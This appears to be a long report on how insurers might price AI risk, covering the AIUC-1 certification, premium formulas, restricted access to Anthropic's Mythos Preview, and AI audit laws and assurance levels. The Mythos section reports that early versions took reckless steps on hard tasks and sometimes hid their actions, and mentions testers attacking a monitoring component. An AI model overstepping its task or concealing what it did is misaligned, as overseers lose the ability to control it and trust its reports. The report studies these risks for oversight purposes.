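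The last step sets AIUC-1 apart. Trout and colleagues liken it to measuring a car's braking distance instead of asking whether the car has brakes. Of the four AI standards and frameworks they compared, only AIUC-1 required a product to reach set scores in standardised tests. ISO 42001, published by the International Organization for Standardization, requires companies to test their systems but sets no scores. It also never mentions hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. AIUC-1 has separate requirements for preventing hallucinations and testing for them, and suggests safeguards such as a filter that checks answers against source documents.

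AIUC revises its standard, AIUC-1, every quarter, while ISO 42001 will probably go about five years between revisions. Frequent revision lets AIUC cover new kinds of attack soon after researchers discover them. But it also means that companies have to comply with requirements that keep changing, as Trout and colleagues admit. An underwriter comparing two certified companies would need to know which version each one passed.

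### From an audit to an insurance policy

The American audit firm Schellman (2026) announced in February that it had become the first firm authorised to audit companies against AIUC-1. The auditor collects evidence that the safeguards and procedures exist and writes a report. AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate. The company must renew the certificate every year, and AIUC repeats its tests each quarter between renewals.

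The results affect what cover the company can buy. According to a favourable profile in the newsletter Why You Should Join, companies with safer systems get better terms, while those with riskier systems have to fix the problems before they can get insurance. The policies cover losses from invented answers, leaked data, harmful or defamatory statements, intellectual-property violations, and mistakes in using tools.

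A certificate can help an underwriter sort applicants quickly, but it doesn't show whether a company passed barely or easily. For that, the underwriter needs to see and understand the detailed results. AIUC can spare an insurer from running the tests, but Trout and colleagues agree that underwriters will still need expertise to interpret the evidence and notice what is missing.

An insurer can also make cover conditional on the certificate. Trout and colleagues note that cyber insurers already dispute claims when a customer has let an information-security certificate lapse or misrepresented it. This gives the customer a strong reason to maintain its safeguards, but if cover stops as soon as an agent fails a test, the company has no insurance when it is most likely to need it. For example, an agent might fail its April test and leak a client's files in May, before the company has fixed the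 fault. It would be fairer to continue cover for a fixed repair period, and the insurer could charge for the extra risk.

### ElevenLabs: certified and insured

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to go live with a policy based on AIUC-1, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). Its platform runs more than three million voice agents, which businesses use for customer support, sales and scheduling.

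Like many of Munich Re's customers, ElevenLabs can use the insurance to reassure buyers. In late 2023, Microsoft promised to protect customers of its Copilot tools against copyright claims, and OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises within months. Trout, Dattani and Kvist say smaller vendors have bought insurance to offer comparable commitments.

To earn its certificate, ElevenLabs put its system through more than 5,000 adversarial simulations modelled on real AI failures, including hallucinations and prompt injection. AIUC says the results "proved the robustness" of the product and allowed "leading insurers" to cover agents that ElevenLabs's customers deploy.

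An underwriter can't set a price from the number of simulations alone. Suppose AIUC divided 5,000 simulations equally among the standard's six areas, about 833 for each, and the system passed them all. By the rule of three, up to 0.36% of similar attacks in any one area could still succeed. If attackers made 100,000 such attempts in a year, as many as 360 might work. AIUC also designed the simulations to be difficult, so they provide little information about how often an agent makes mistakes on ordinary calls.

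The certificate is also weaker evidence about ElevenLabs's customers than about ElevenLabs. There was roughly one simulation for every 600 agents on the platform. That may be enough to test safeguards that all the agents share, but each business can give its agent different instructions and tools. An agent that books dental appointments poses very different risks from one that can move money between bank accounts, even if both have the same voice and filters.

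AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board, in its *Response to Consultation*, that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled, and that banks should check each use separately. By the same reasoning, insurers would need to look at how each ElevenLabs customer has set up its agent, or at least limit cover to uses similar to those tested.

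### The July 2026 proposal

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 paper led by AIUC, proposes that the wider insurance industry adopt repeated testing. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, works at AIUC, and Kvist and Dattani are among the 37 authors. The others come from a range of organizations, including insurers, brokers, AI developers and universities. Apart from Trout, the authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

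Trout and colleagues would keep questionnaires for some purposes, but not as the main evidence about an AI system. Insurers would require red teaming, as well as performance evaluations that measure how well an agent does its normal work. Trout and colleagues also suggest chaos testing for groups of agents that work together. The tester deliberately introduces a fault, such as making one agent pass false data to the others, and checks whether they notice or repeat the error.

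In the first stage, an auditor would examine the company's technical safeguards, working procedures and legal policies every year, and testers would return about every three months. If the length of task an agent can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 1.7-fold between quarterly tests and eightfold between annual questionnaires. Even with quarterly testing, a company can change its model the day after a test. AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board recommends reassessing a system after important changes to its model, instructions, tools or permissions, whenever those changes occur.

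The audit would have two rounds, with time in between for the company to fix any faults. Trout and colleagues expect early customers to accept this work because they want both the cover and the certificate. That is plausible for a vendor like ElevenLabs, which can show the certificate to buyers, but less so for a law firm that uses an agent only to summarise its own documents. The firm would gain little from the certificate, and its broker could look for an insurer with a shorter form, as Schwarcz and Wolff warn.

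The second stage is meant to reduce the burden by using data from cloud companies and model providers. Their records could show which tools an agent uses, how often it takes important actions, and whether people are approving those actions as planned. They could also show that a customer-support agent has gradually started giving financial advice, which insurers would miss if they relied on an annual form. But providers would have to agree to share the data, and customers might not want their insurer to see it.

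### How a test score becomes a premium

Trout and colleagues give a simple formula for the price:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of an incident per use of the agent, and exposure is the number of uses. The next three terms adjust the price for the agent's design and safeguards, the industry it works in, and the chance that many customers suffer the same failure at once.

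Under the proposal, insurers would use performance evaluations to estimate the probability of a loss until they have enough claims data. Red teaming would help them estimate its severity by showing the worst things a tester can make the agent do. Trout and colleagues see two advantages in these tests over averages from past claims: they measure the particular system, which may be much safer than another built on the same model, and they measure it as it is now.

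Insurers can't easily estimate claims from test results because only some failures lead to claims. Suppose customers use an agent 2 million times a year and it fails in 0.05% of tests. At that rate, it would fail 1,000 times a year. If 1% of those failures became claims, at an average cost of $20,000, the insurer should expect ten claims a year costing $200,000 in total.

The 1% is the least certain number in this calculation, because customers may not notice a failure or may lose nothing by it. If between 0.1% and 5% of failures become claims, the expected cost is between $20,000 and $1 million. Testing the agent again would not narrow that range, because a test measures only how often the agent fails.

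The table shows the expected annual cost for three failure rates, with the same 2 million uses and $20,000 per claim.

| Share of failures that become claims | Agent fails 0.02% of the time | Agent fails 0.05% of the time | Agent fails 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $8,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 1% | $80,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| 5% | $400,000 | $1 million | $2 million |

An underwriter can learn from a good test which column applies, but not which row. The possible cost ranges from $8,000 to $2 million without the test, and with it the highest possible cost is still fifty times the lowest. The formula has no separate term for the share of failures that become claims, so the underwriter has to include a guess about that share in another term.

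Test scores can still help an insurer set fair relative prices. If two retailers use similar refund agents and one agent fails twice as often, the retailer using it should pay about twice as much, assuming the same share of failures leads to claims at both. The insurer can make this comparison before it knows the right price for either.

The insurer can also estimate the share of failures that become claims by pooling data from all its customers. Suppose 100 insured companies each have 1,000 failures in a year and together make 1,000 claims. The insurer then has good evidence that about 1% of failures become claims, and can apply that figure to a new customer. This works best if it groups similar uses, since a wrong answer about opening hours is much less likely to cause a claim than a wrong answer about a medicine's dose. It also requires companies to record their failures, including harmless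 ones. AIUC has asked the Financial Stability Board to support a common way of classifying incidents and near misses, which would make these records easier to combine.

The cost of each claim is uncertain too. Trout and colleagues suggest using the cost of similar incidents that didn't involve AI, such as ordinary data breaches. That seems reasonable for familiar kinds of harm, but probably works less well for an agent that makes thousands of mistakes before anyone stops it.

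The remaining adjustments depend mostly on judgment. If the underwriter raises the $200,000 by 50% because the agent works in finance, reduces the result by 20% for strong safeguards, and adds 25% for the chance of shared failures, the expected cost becomes $300,000. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is about $333,000. These percentages are invented, but any real ones would be based on little claims data at first.

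Trout and colleagues hope that a common scoring system will eventually replace some of this judgment. American property insurers already use one for fire protection. It scores a community from 0 to 105.5 on things such as its water supply and the training of its fire department, and a better score lowers premiums. A similar score for AI agents would be more useful for pricing than a pass-or-fail certificate, but somebody would need to check that agents with better scores cause fewer claims.

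### Underwriters Laboratories

The main historical model for AIUC-1 is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which property insurers founded in 1894 because electrical equipment was causing fires. UL wrote standards, tested products and certified those that passed. Insurers came to treat its mark as a sign that a product was insurable, and shops and wholesale buyers looked for it too. No law required manufacturers to follow UL's standards, but building and electrical codes later relied on them.

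Trout and colleagues describe a more recent example, a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in a circuit. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and issued a standard in late 1996, and the American electrical code began to require the device in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failures fell 27%, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. The device may have contributed, but wiring and appliances also changed over that period, so the figures can't show how much of the drop was due to the standard.

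UL shows that insurers can jointly pay for expertise that none of them would want to fund alone, and smaller AI insurers need a similar arrangement.

AI agents are harder to certify than lamps because they change much faster. The sparking device took about four years to go from investigation to legal requirement. At the current rate, the length of task that agents can complete would double 12 times in that period. Trout and colleagues acknowledge this and want standards for agents to change much faster than those for appliances.

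UL's founders also shared control of it, whereas one start-up controls AIUC-1 and has its own insurance business to promote. More than 60 security leaders from large companies belong to the consortium behind the standard, according to Schellman, and they can push for requirements that protect buyers. But insurers that compete with AIUC may not want to depend on its tests.

### The conflict of interest

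In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too generous. AIUC could similarly win more customers by making its tests easier to pass.

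AIUC's founders answer that its insurance business has the opposite effect, because AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused claims. This is a good reason to prefer AIUC to a tester with no stake in the result. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 500 firms selling AI assurance services in the UK alone, and argue that such firms usually don't pay enough when they are wrong.

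The strength of this answer depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. According to its ElevenLabs announcement, other insurers offer the policy, so they probably pay at least part of any claim. If they pay nearly all of it, AIUC's main risk is that they will stop working with it, and an insurance agent paid by commission has the same weakness. A company can also hold a certificate without buying insurance. If that company's AI agent fails, AIUC's reputation suffers, but AIUC has no claim to pay.

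The insurance business could also affect what goes into the standard. An insurer has a financial reason to prevent harms that its policies cover, but less reason to prevent harms that nobody can sue over. Trout and colleagues concede in a footnote that insurers will balance everyone's interests well only to the extent that the law makes the right people pay for harm.

Outside auditors provide some protection, but AIUC accredits them itself. Schellman also audits companies against ISO 42001, but its accreditation for that work comes from ANAB, a separate American accreditation body. Zeltser adds that the company seeking an AIUC-1 certificate chooses its auditor, so auditors may compete by promising a quick and easy process. The company also chooses which agent to certify, so it could certify a cautious customer-service agent and mention the certificate when selling a riskier one. An underwriter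 should therefore ask which agent, model version, tools and data the audit covered, and see the latest quarterly results as well as the certificate.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest. It told the Financial Stability Board that banks should be free to use any equivalent method, and warned that relying on a few testing firms could spread "correlated false confidence". For insurers, that would mean underpricing many policies because of the same mistake.

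Trout and colleagues also disclose the conflict. They say they applied the same criteria to all four standards and used only each one's published text, and that co-authors from outside AIUC reviewed the comparison but took no position on which standard was better. These precautions help, but they don't settle whether the criteria were right. Criteria such as frequent revision and required test scores favour AIUC-1. An underwriter might care more about whether certified companies have fewer claims, and AIUC-1 is too new for anyone to know.

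### The model underneath the agent

AIUC-1 is mainly a standard for businesses that build or use agents, and has no controls for the companies that train the underlying models. A certified business must check how its model supplier handles data, security and compliance. It must also set up or document safeguards against the use of its system for cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. Zeltser warns that a company can satisfy some of these requirements with documents alone.

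This weakness is minor for an insurer covering a refund agent, because if a model update makes the agent less reliable, the next quarterly test may show it, even if AIUC can't tell what the developer changed. But an insurer covering a frontier developer would need to know what the model can do with its safeguards removed, and AIUC did not design its standard to assess that.

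## Claude Mythos Preview: a model most outsiders could not test

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to organisations it had vetted. An insurer with a good tester can learn something about a customer-service agent just by talking to it, but almost nobody outside Anthropic could do that with Mythos Preview. Two months after the announcement, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argued that insurers can't meaningfully price a model that nobody independent can examine.

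### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at breaking into software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic feared that attackers with such a model would make cyberattacks more frequent and destructive, so it wanted defenders to have the model first.

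Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, received access, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. None of the eleven was an insurer. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and required each organisation to meet its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

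Anthropic's safety policy did not require any of this, according to a footnote in the company's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model. Some people in insurance suspected a marketing stunt. Tristan Fletcher, who runs a firm that insures commodity prices, told Insurance Times (2026) that the model was probably a real jump in capability, presented in a way that flattered Anthropic.

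### What an insurer could find out

How much the restriction matters depends on what the insurer covers. A cyber insurer wants to know how many more attacks its customers will suffer once criminals have a model this capable. An insurer covering Anthropic, or a company that uses the model, also wants to know how often the model itself will do damage.

Anthropic's *System Card* is more than 240 pages long and frank in places. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, the one that most reliably behaved as its developer intended, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it fails, and people supervise it less closely because it rarely does. An underwriter would recognise this as lower frequency and higher severity. Early versions took reckless steps to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, apparently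 hid what they had done.

But readers of the *System Card* had to take some important claims on trust. Anthropic said that human research, not help from AI, explained the model's rapid improvement, but admitted that this was the evidence it could least support in public because the details were "research-sensitive". It gave external reviewers more detail. Three days after publishing a companion report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic corrected it to make clear that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not all of it. An insurer relying on the monitoring would care a great deal about that difference, but an outside reader could hardly have spotted the mistake.

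The best public evidence from outside the company is the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The British institute found that the model succeeded in 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also had the model attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed it.

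A cyber insurer can't use these results to estimate how many claims to expect. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company. This matters particularly to cyber insurers because they need to decide how much less to charge customers with good defences.

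The results also depend on how much the tester spends. The institute allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At Anthropic's price for partners of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, an attempt that used the whole allowance would cost $2,500 to $12,500. The model was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money might do better. The figures were out of date within about a month. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which the first version had failed, in three of ten.

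Anthropic's partners could use the model on their own systems, and by June it had helped them find more than 10,000 serious flaws. This is good evidence of what the model can find, but little evidence of how often it damaged something or gave a partner bad advice. Partners also had some reason to judge the model generously, since Anthropic had promised participants up to $100 million in free use.

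Actuaries could still learn from other people's tests of the model. In *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?*, Weiss compared the institute's results with those of XBOW, a security firm that Anthropic had invited to test the model. XBOW found that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at discovering flaws in websites, but Weiss noticed that the gap narrowed when every model had a large budget. He suggested that actuaries might reconsider how often they expect cyberattacks, but didn't say how much their estimates should change. In *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage*, Garlick (2026) found that insurers at first responded mainly by changing policy wordings and exclusions rather than prices.

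### What each level of access can reveal

An outsider without access to a model before release must wait and test the public product, but Mythos Preview had no public product. Even when a model has one, its safeguards may hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits may prevent the tester from running enough trials.

Testers who are given access may see very different amounts of the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out categories of access that later work has built on. With black-box access, testers can only ask questions and read the answers, which is enough to estimate how often a refund agent makes ordinary mistakes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it lets testers observe how the actual system behaves, whatever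 is going on inside.

Black-box testing is much weaker at finding rare failures, since nobody can try every question. It can also leave the cause of a good result unclear. If a model refuses to write an attack, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter in front of it. An insurer would want to know which, because a developer can switch a filter off for a favoured customer. Some developers help by giving testers a version without the filters.

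Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of beginning its reply to a criminal's request with "Sure", a tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it happen. With access to the probabilities, the tester can read the figure after asking once. That probability doesn't show whether the rest of the reply would help the criminal.

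With white-box access, the assessor can inspect everything inside the model and train it further. Software can then calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a question would push the model towards a forbidden answer. Further training can bring out dangerous abilities that the model doesn't normally display, which matters if somebody might steal the model. Anthropic used white-box methods on Mythos Preview to look for signs that it recognised a test without mentioning it. An outsider who saw only the model's answers could not have checked this.

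Even a complete view of the model would not show an assessor how the developer made it or what has already gone wrong. That requires what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, how customers use the model, and the developer's test results. An underwriter might learn more from a year of incident records than from the model's internals, and would need fewer specialists to read them. The training data would also matter to an insurer covering copyright claims.

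*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds time to the list. The AI Security Institute and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper proposes three overall levels of access. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information and might be enough for a minor update. AL2 provides grey-box access and substantial information, for a significant jump in capability. AL3 provides white-box access and comprehensive information, for a step change. Anthropic called Mythos Preview's hacking abilities a "step change", so the model seems to call for AL3.

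These levels concern dangerous capabilities, but a developer's insurer would also be exposed to weak security, poor decisions by managers, and models that only the developer's staff use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine the whole company. (Two of the many authors work for AIUC.) They define four levels of assurance, and at the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer. The top two levels are not yet feasible, even with the developer's full cooperation, so for now an insurer allowed to inspect the company would still have to rely partly on what the developer said.

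### Gallagher Re's argument

Gallagher Re published *Anthropic's Fourth Way* in June 2026. Ed Pocock, its head of cyber security, treats restricted distribution as a new category alongside open-source, open-weight and fully proprietary models. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes him as saying, "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." Without independent evaluation, insurers would charge extra for the uncertainty and might come to treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety.

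The report also criticises benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) lists five faults:

- Benchmarks measure performance rather than behaviour, so a model with a high score can still invent facts or make inconsistent decisions that lead to claims.
- Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.
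- Narrow tests encourage developers to build models that behave alike, which concentrates insurers' risk.
- Current methods don't measure whether many policyholders could suffer the same failure at once.
- The range of possible inputs is practically infinite, and fixed safeguards can't cover it.

Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once all of them score highly. Gallagher Re cites a score of about 98% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on HumanEval, a programming test. If two applicants' models score 97% and 98%, an underwriter learns almost nothing about which applicant is more likely to make a claim.

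Most of this is persuasive, but the point about similar models is more speculative, because so few companies make the leading models that insurers' risk would be concentrated anyway. Shared failures are easier to measure than the list suggests. Suppose a tester gives two models the same 10,000 tasks and each fails 100. Unrelated failures would overlap on about one task, so if both models failed on 60 of the same tasks, an insurer should not count them as separate risks.

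The five faults, however, have little to do with restricted access. Benchmarks are just as poor a guide to claims when anyone can buy the model. Even if Anthropic had let every insurer run HumanEval on Mythos Preview, the results would not have helped them set a price. Gallagher Re recommends testing with realistic inputs, under attack, and repeatedly as models change. That requires better methods as well as access, and Pocock's slogan covers only access.

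### Whether an insurer could price it anyway

Insurers can price risks they understand poorly, as they did for years with cyber risk. Suppose an insurer offers $10 million of cover and thinks the chance of a total loss in a year is between 0.5% and 5%. The expected loss is then between $50,000 and $500,000, and a cautious insurer will charge for something near the top. If a good evaluation showed the chance was 1%, the expected loss would be $100,000. Without that evaluation, a customer might pay about five times as much or give up on insurance. Pocock's complaint makes most sense as one about price, because insurers charge more when they can't assess the risk well, and the safest customers overpay the most.

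An independent evaluation also doesn't have to be open to everyone. Munich Re prices cover for its customers' fraud models by examining records the customers provide. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under strict terms. Anthropic vetted about 200 organisations in two months, and in June it listed safety testers among its priorities for further access. Letting in one more laboratory, to work on behalf of several insurers, would not have been a big change.

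Gallagher Re acknowledges the AI Security Institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview but thinks insurers need wider independent access, according to Global Reinsurance. For a cyber insurer, the evaluation is a decent substitute for that access because it measures what an attacker could do. An insurer covering an engineering firm that wants to use the model on its own software needs evidence that the evaluation doesn't provide, such as how often the model deletes the wrong file.

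Similar models also appeared quickly. Gallagher Re's report notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed comparably in the institute's hacking tests, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months. This matters for cyber insurance because a criminal can use any capable model. However, publicly available models can still have restrictions. OpenAI, too, gives only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

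For an insurer covering the developer, a rival's model is a poor substitute. Two models with the same hacking score can have very different safeguards, as otherwise similar models did in the copyright experiment that Trout and colleagues cite. An insurer that used GPT-5.5's results to price a policy for Anthropic would be assuming that both companies' models have equally good safeguards, when any difference between them is what it most needs to measure.

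### Why a developer might keep an insurer out

Trade secrets are one reason for refusing access. *Behold Mythos!* records that Anthropic did not disclose the size, design, training data or training methods of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Charnock and colleagues warn that a tester with grey-box access could work out some of a model's design from its word probabilities. People who assess several developers might also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. An insurer would want to cover several developers to spread its risk. On a large policy, it would also share the risk with other insurers, who might ask to see the same material.

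Access could also help criminals. An assessor who learns how to get past a model's safeguards has information worth stealing, and an assessor given a version that never refuses could misuse it directly. Weiss mentions reports that somebody had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos. Well-tried precautions include temporary accounts, reading rooms on the developer's premises, and software that lets an assessor run white-box tests without copying the model. Charnock and colleagues think these can probably manage the risk, although the developer would have to spare skilled staff to run them.

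Disclosure in a lawsuit is harder to guard against. Suppose a developer tells its insurer in May that a safeguard failed 2% of tests, and in July somebody gets past that safeguard and causes harm. The victim's lawyers would want the insurer's file because it shows that the developer knew about the weakness. A confidentiality agreement stops the insurer from volunteering the file but generally doesn't stop a court from ordering its release. But if the developer withholds the test result, the insurer may refuse to pay, arguing that the developer hid a known weakness. A developer's lawyers may well prefer an application form with few questions, or no policy at all.

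This objection is weaker for problems the developer has already recorded, because a court could also demand the developer's own files, and stronger for problems that only the insurer's assessor would have found. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith auditing, on condition that it leaves no gap in liability. Such a law would be difficult to draft. If it kept an assessor's findings out of court altogether, developers would be more open with insurers, but victims would find it harder to prove negligence.

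A developer also has to want the insurance. Anthropic benefited from giving its partners access because they repaired software that attackers might otherwise have used the model to exploit. An insurer offers money after a loss, and at the limits Trout expects, the amount would be small for a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require explicit AI cover from frontier developers that bid for public contracts. A developer might then open its records to win the contract, even if the policy itself was worth little to it.

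### What outsiders can test now

On 9 June 2026, the day before Gallagher Re's report made the news, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards for general use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) records that the company suspended access to both models three days later. It restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations after the US government lifted export controls. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest versions were Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Mythos 5.2 is still available only to vetted organisations.

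An insurer can therefore learn a lot about Mythos 5.2 by testing Fable 5.2. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. An insurer covering a business that uses the model to write reports or ordinary software needs to test the public version anyway. But testing Fable doesn't show what the model would do in cybersecurity or biology if the safeguards were missing or failed, which is what an insurer covering Anthropic would most want to know. Security teams and life scientists can apply for the access needed to test this, but an underwriter is not an obvious candidate for either programme.

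The pace of replacement is a problem even for outsiders with access. An insurer that wrote a one-year policy when Mythos Preview appeared would have seen three successors by the eighth month. Anthropic's own assessment of the danger also changed. In April it rated the overall risk from misaligned models as very low. It later raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk to low, a change it discussed in its August 2026 Risk Report and attributes to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

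## Independent audits: whether an insurer can rely on someone else's experts

An insurer that can't examine a frontier developer's models may be able to rely on an independent auditor, who checks a company's systems, records and practices against stated criteria. Under a law the governor signed on 6 July 2026, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. California and New York already had safety laws for these companies, but as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, neither state required a yearly independent audit.

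### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a summary of its risk assessments with every new model. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties, and assesses its internal controls in detail.

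The developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it will treat a model as dangerous. Suppose it promises to test how much each new model helps with biological weapons and to hold back any model that scores above 60%. The auditor can check that the developer ran the test and kept its promise. The Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 60% was a sensible threshold or to estimate how likely a disaster is. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the audit doesn't have to cover this duty, which is in a separate part of the Act.

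The rules on who may audit are fairly loose. An auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring a specialist laboratory as a subcontractor. The developer picks and pays the auditor, but can't make the fee depend on the findings. Neither may have a financial interest in the other.

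That last rule could cause trouble for an insurer that wants to do the audit itself. An insurer that would have to pay the developer's claims arguably has a financial interest in the developer, and the Act doesn't define the term. Until a court or regulator defines it, an insurer would be safer using a separate firm.

The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may forbid copying or restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state also receives the redacted version. If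 officials obtain the full report, the Act exempts it from public-records requests, so an insurer couldn't get it that way.

However, the Act does not prohibit a developer from giving its insurer the full report. An insurer can make that a condition of cover, and probably should, because a developer would want to redact the details of a safeguard that failed. Even then, the insurer may see only the auditor's conclusions if the evidence behind them never left the developer's office.

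A developer that skips the audit, or breaks its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that. Only the attorney general can bring a case. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that does poor work.

### California's register and the voluntary promises

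California has focused on the auditors. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A 2025 draft of AB 1405 would also have let members of the public report an auditor's misconduct. The agency due to run the scheme expected it to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

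An insurer could use the register to rule out firms that don't meet the state's standards. It would be less useful for choosing between the firms that do, because an honest and independent auditor may still be bad at finding a weakness in a frontier model.

Some developers have also voluntarily promised to accept outside scrutiny. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed evaluators from outside organisations, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Later that month both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not enforceable in court.

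An evaluator who works inside a developer could watch managers make decisions that an annual auditor has to reconstruct from records. An insurer would benefit only if the evaluator were allowed to share some findings with it. The insurer would also need protection because a developer that volunteers access can withdraw it halfway through a policy. It could require notice if the developer ends or narrows the arrangement, and reserve the right to change the terms of cover.

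### Four levels of assurance

An AI audit can involve anything from a few weeks of questions to years of supervision. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, has proposed a scale to distinguish these levels of scrutiny. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, and its funders include AIUC and employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. AIUC would gain if insurers came to depend on outside assessments.

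Brundage and colleagues call the steps on this scale AI Assurance Levels. Each level describes how much confidence an audit justifies, which depends on the auditor's access, the time spent, and how much the auditor takes on trust. The costs in the table are the group's own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor can use | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
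| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some documents and interviews | Deliberate concealment; practices that differ from the documents |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, test logs, computing records, past incidents, wider interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
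| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to every model, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

A level 1 auditor might read the developer's rule for releasing a model and ask staff whether they followed it. A level 2 auditor would look at the records of the decision and rerun some of the developer's tests to see whether the results matched. These checks could reveal that a developer had reported only its best results. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be ready by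 early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

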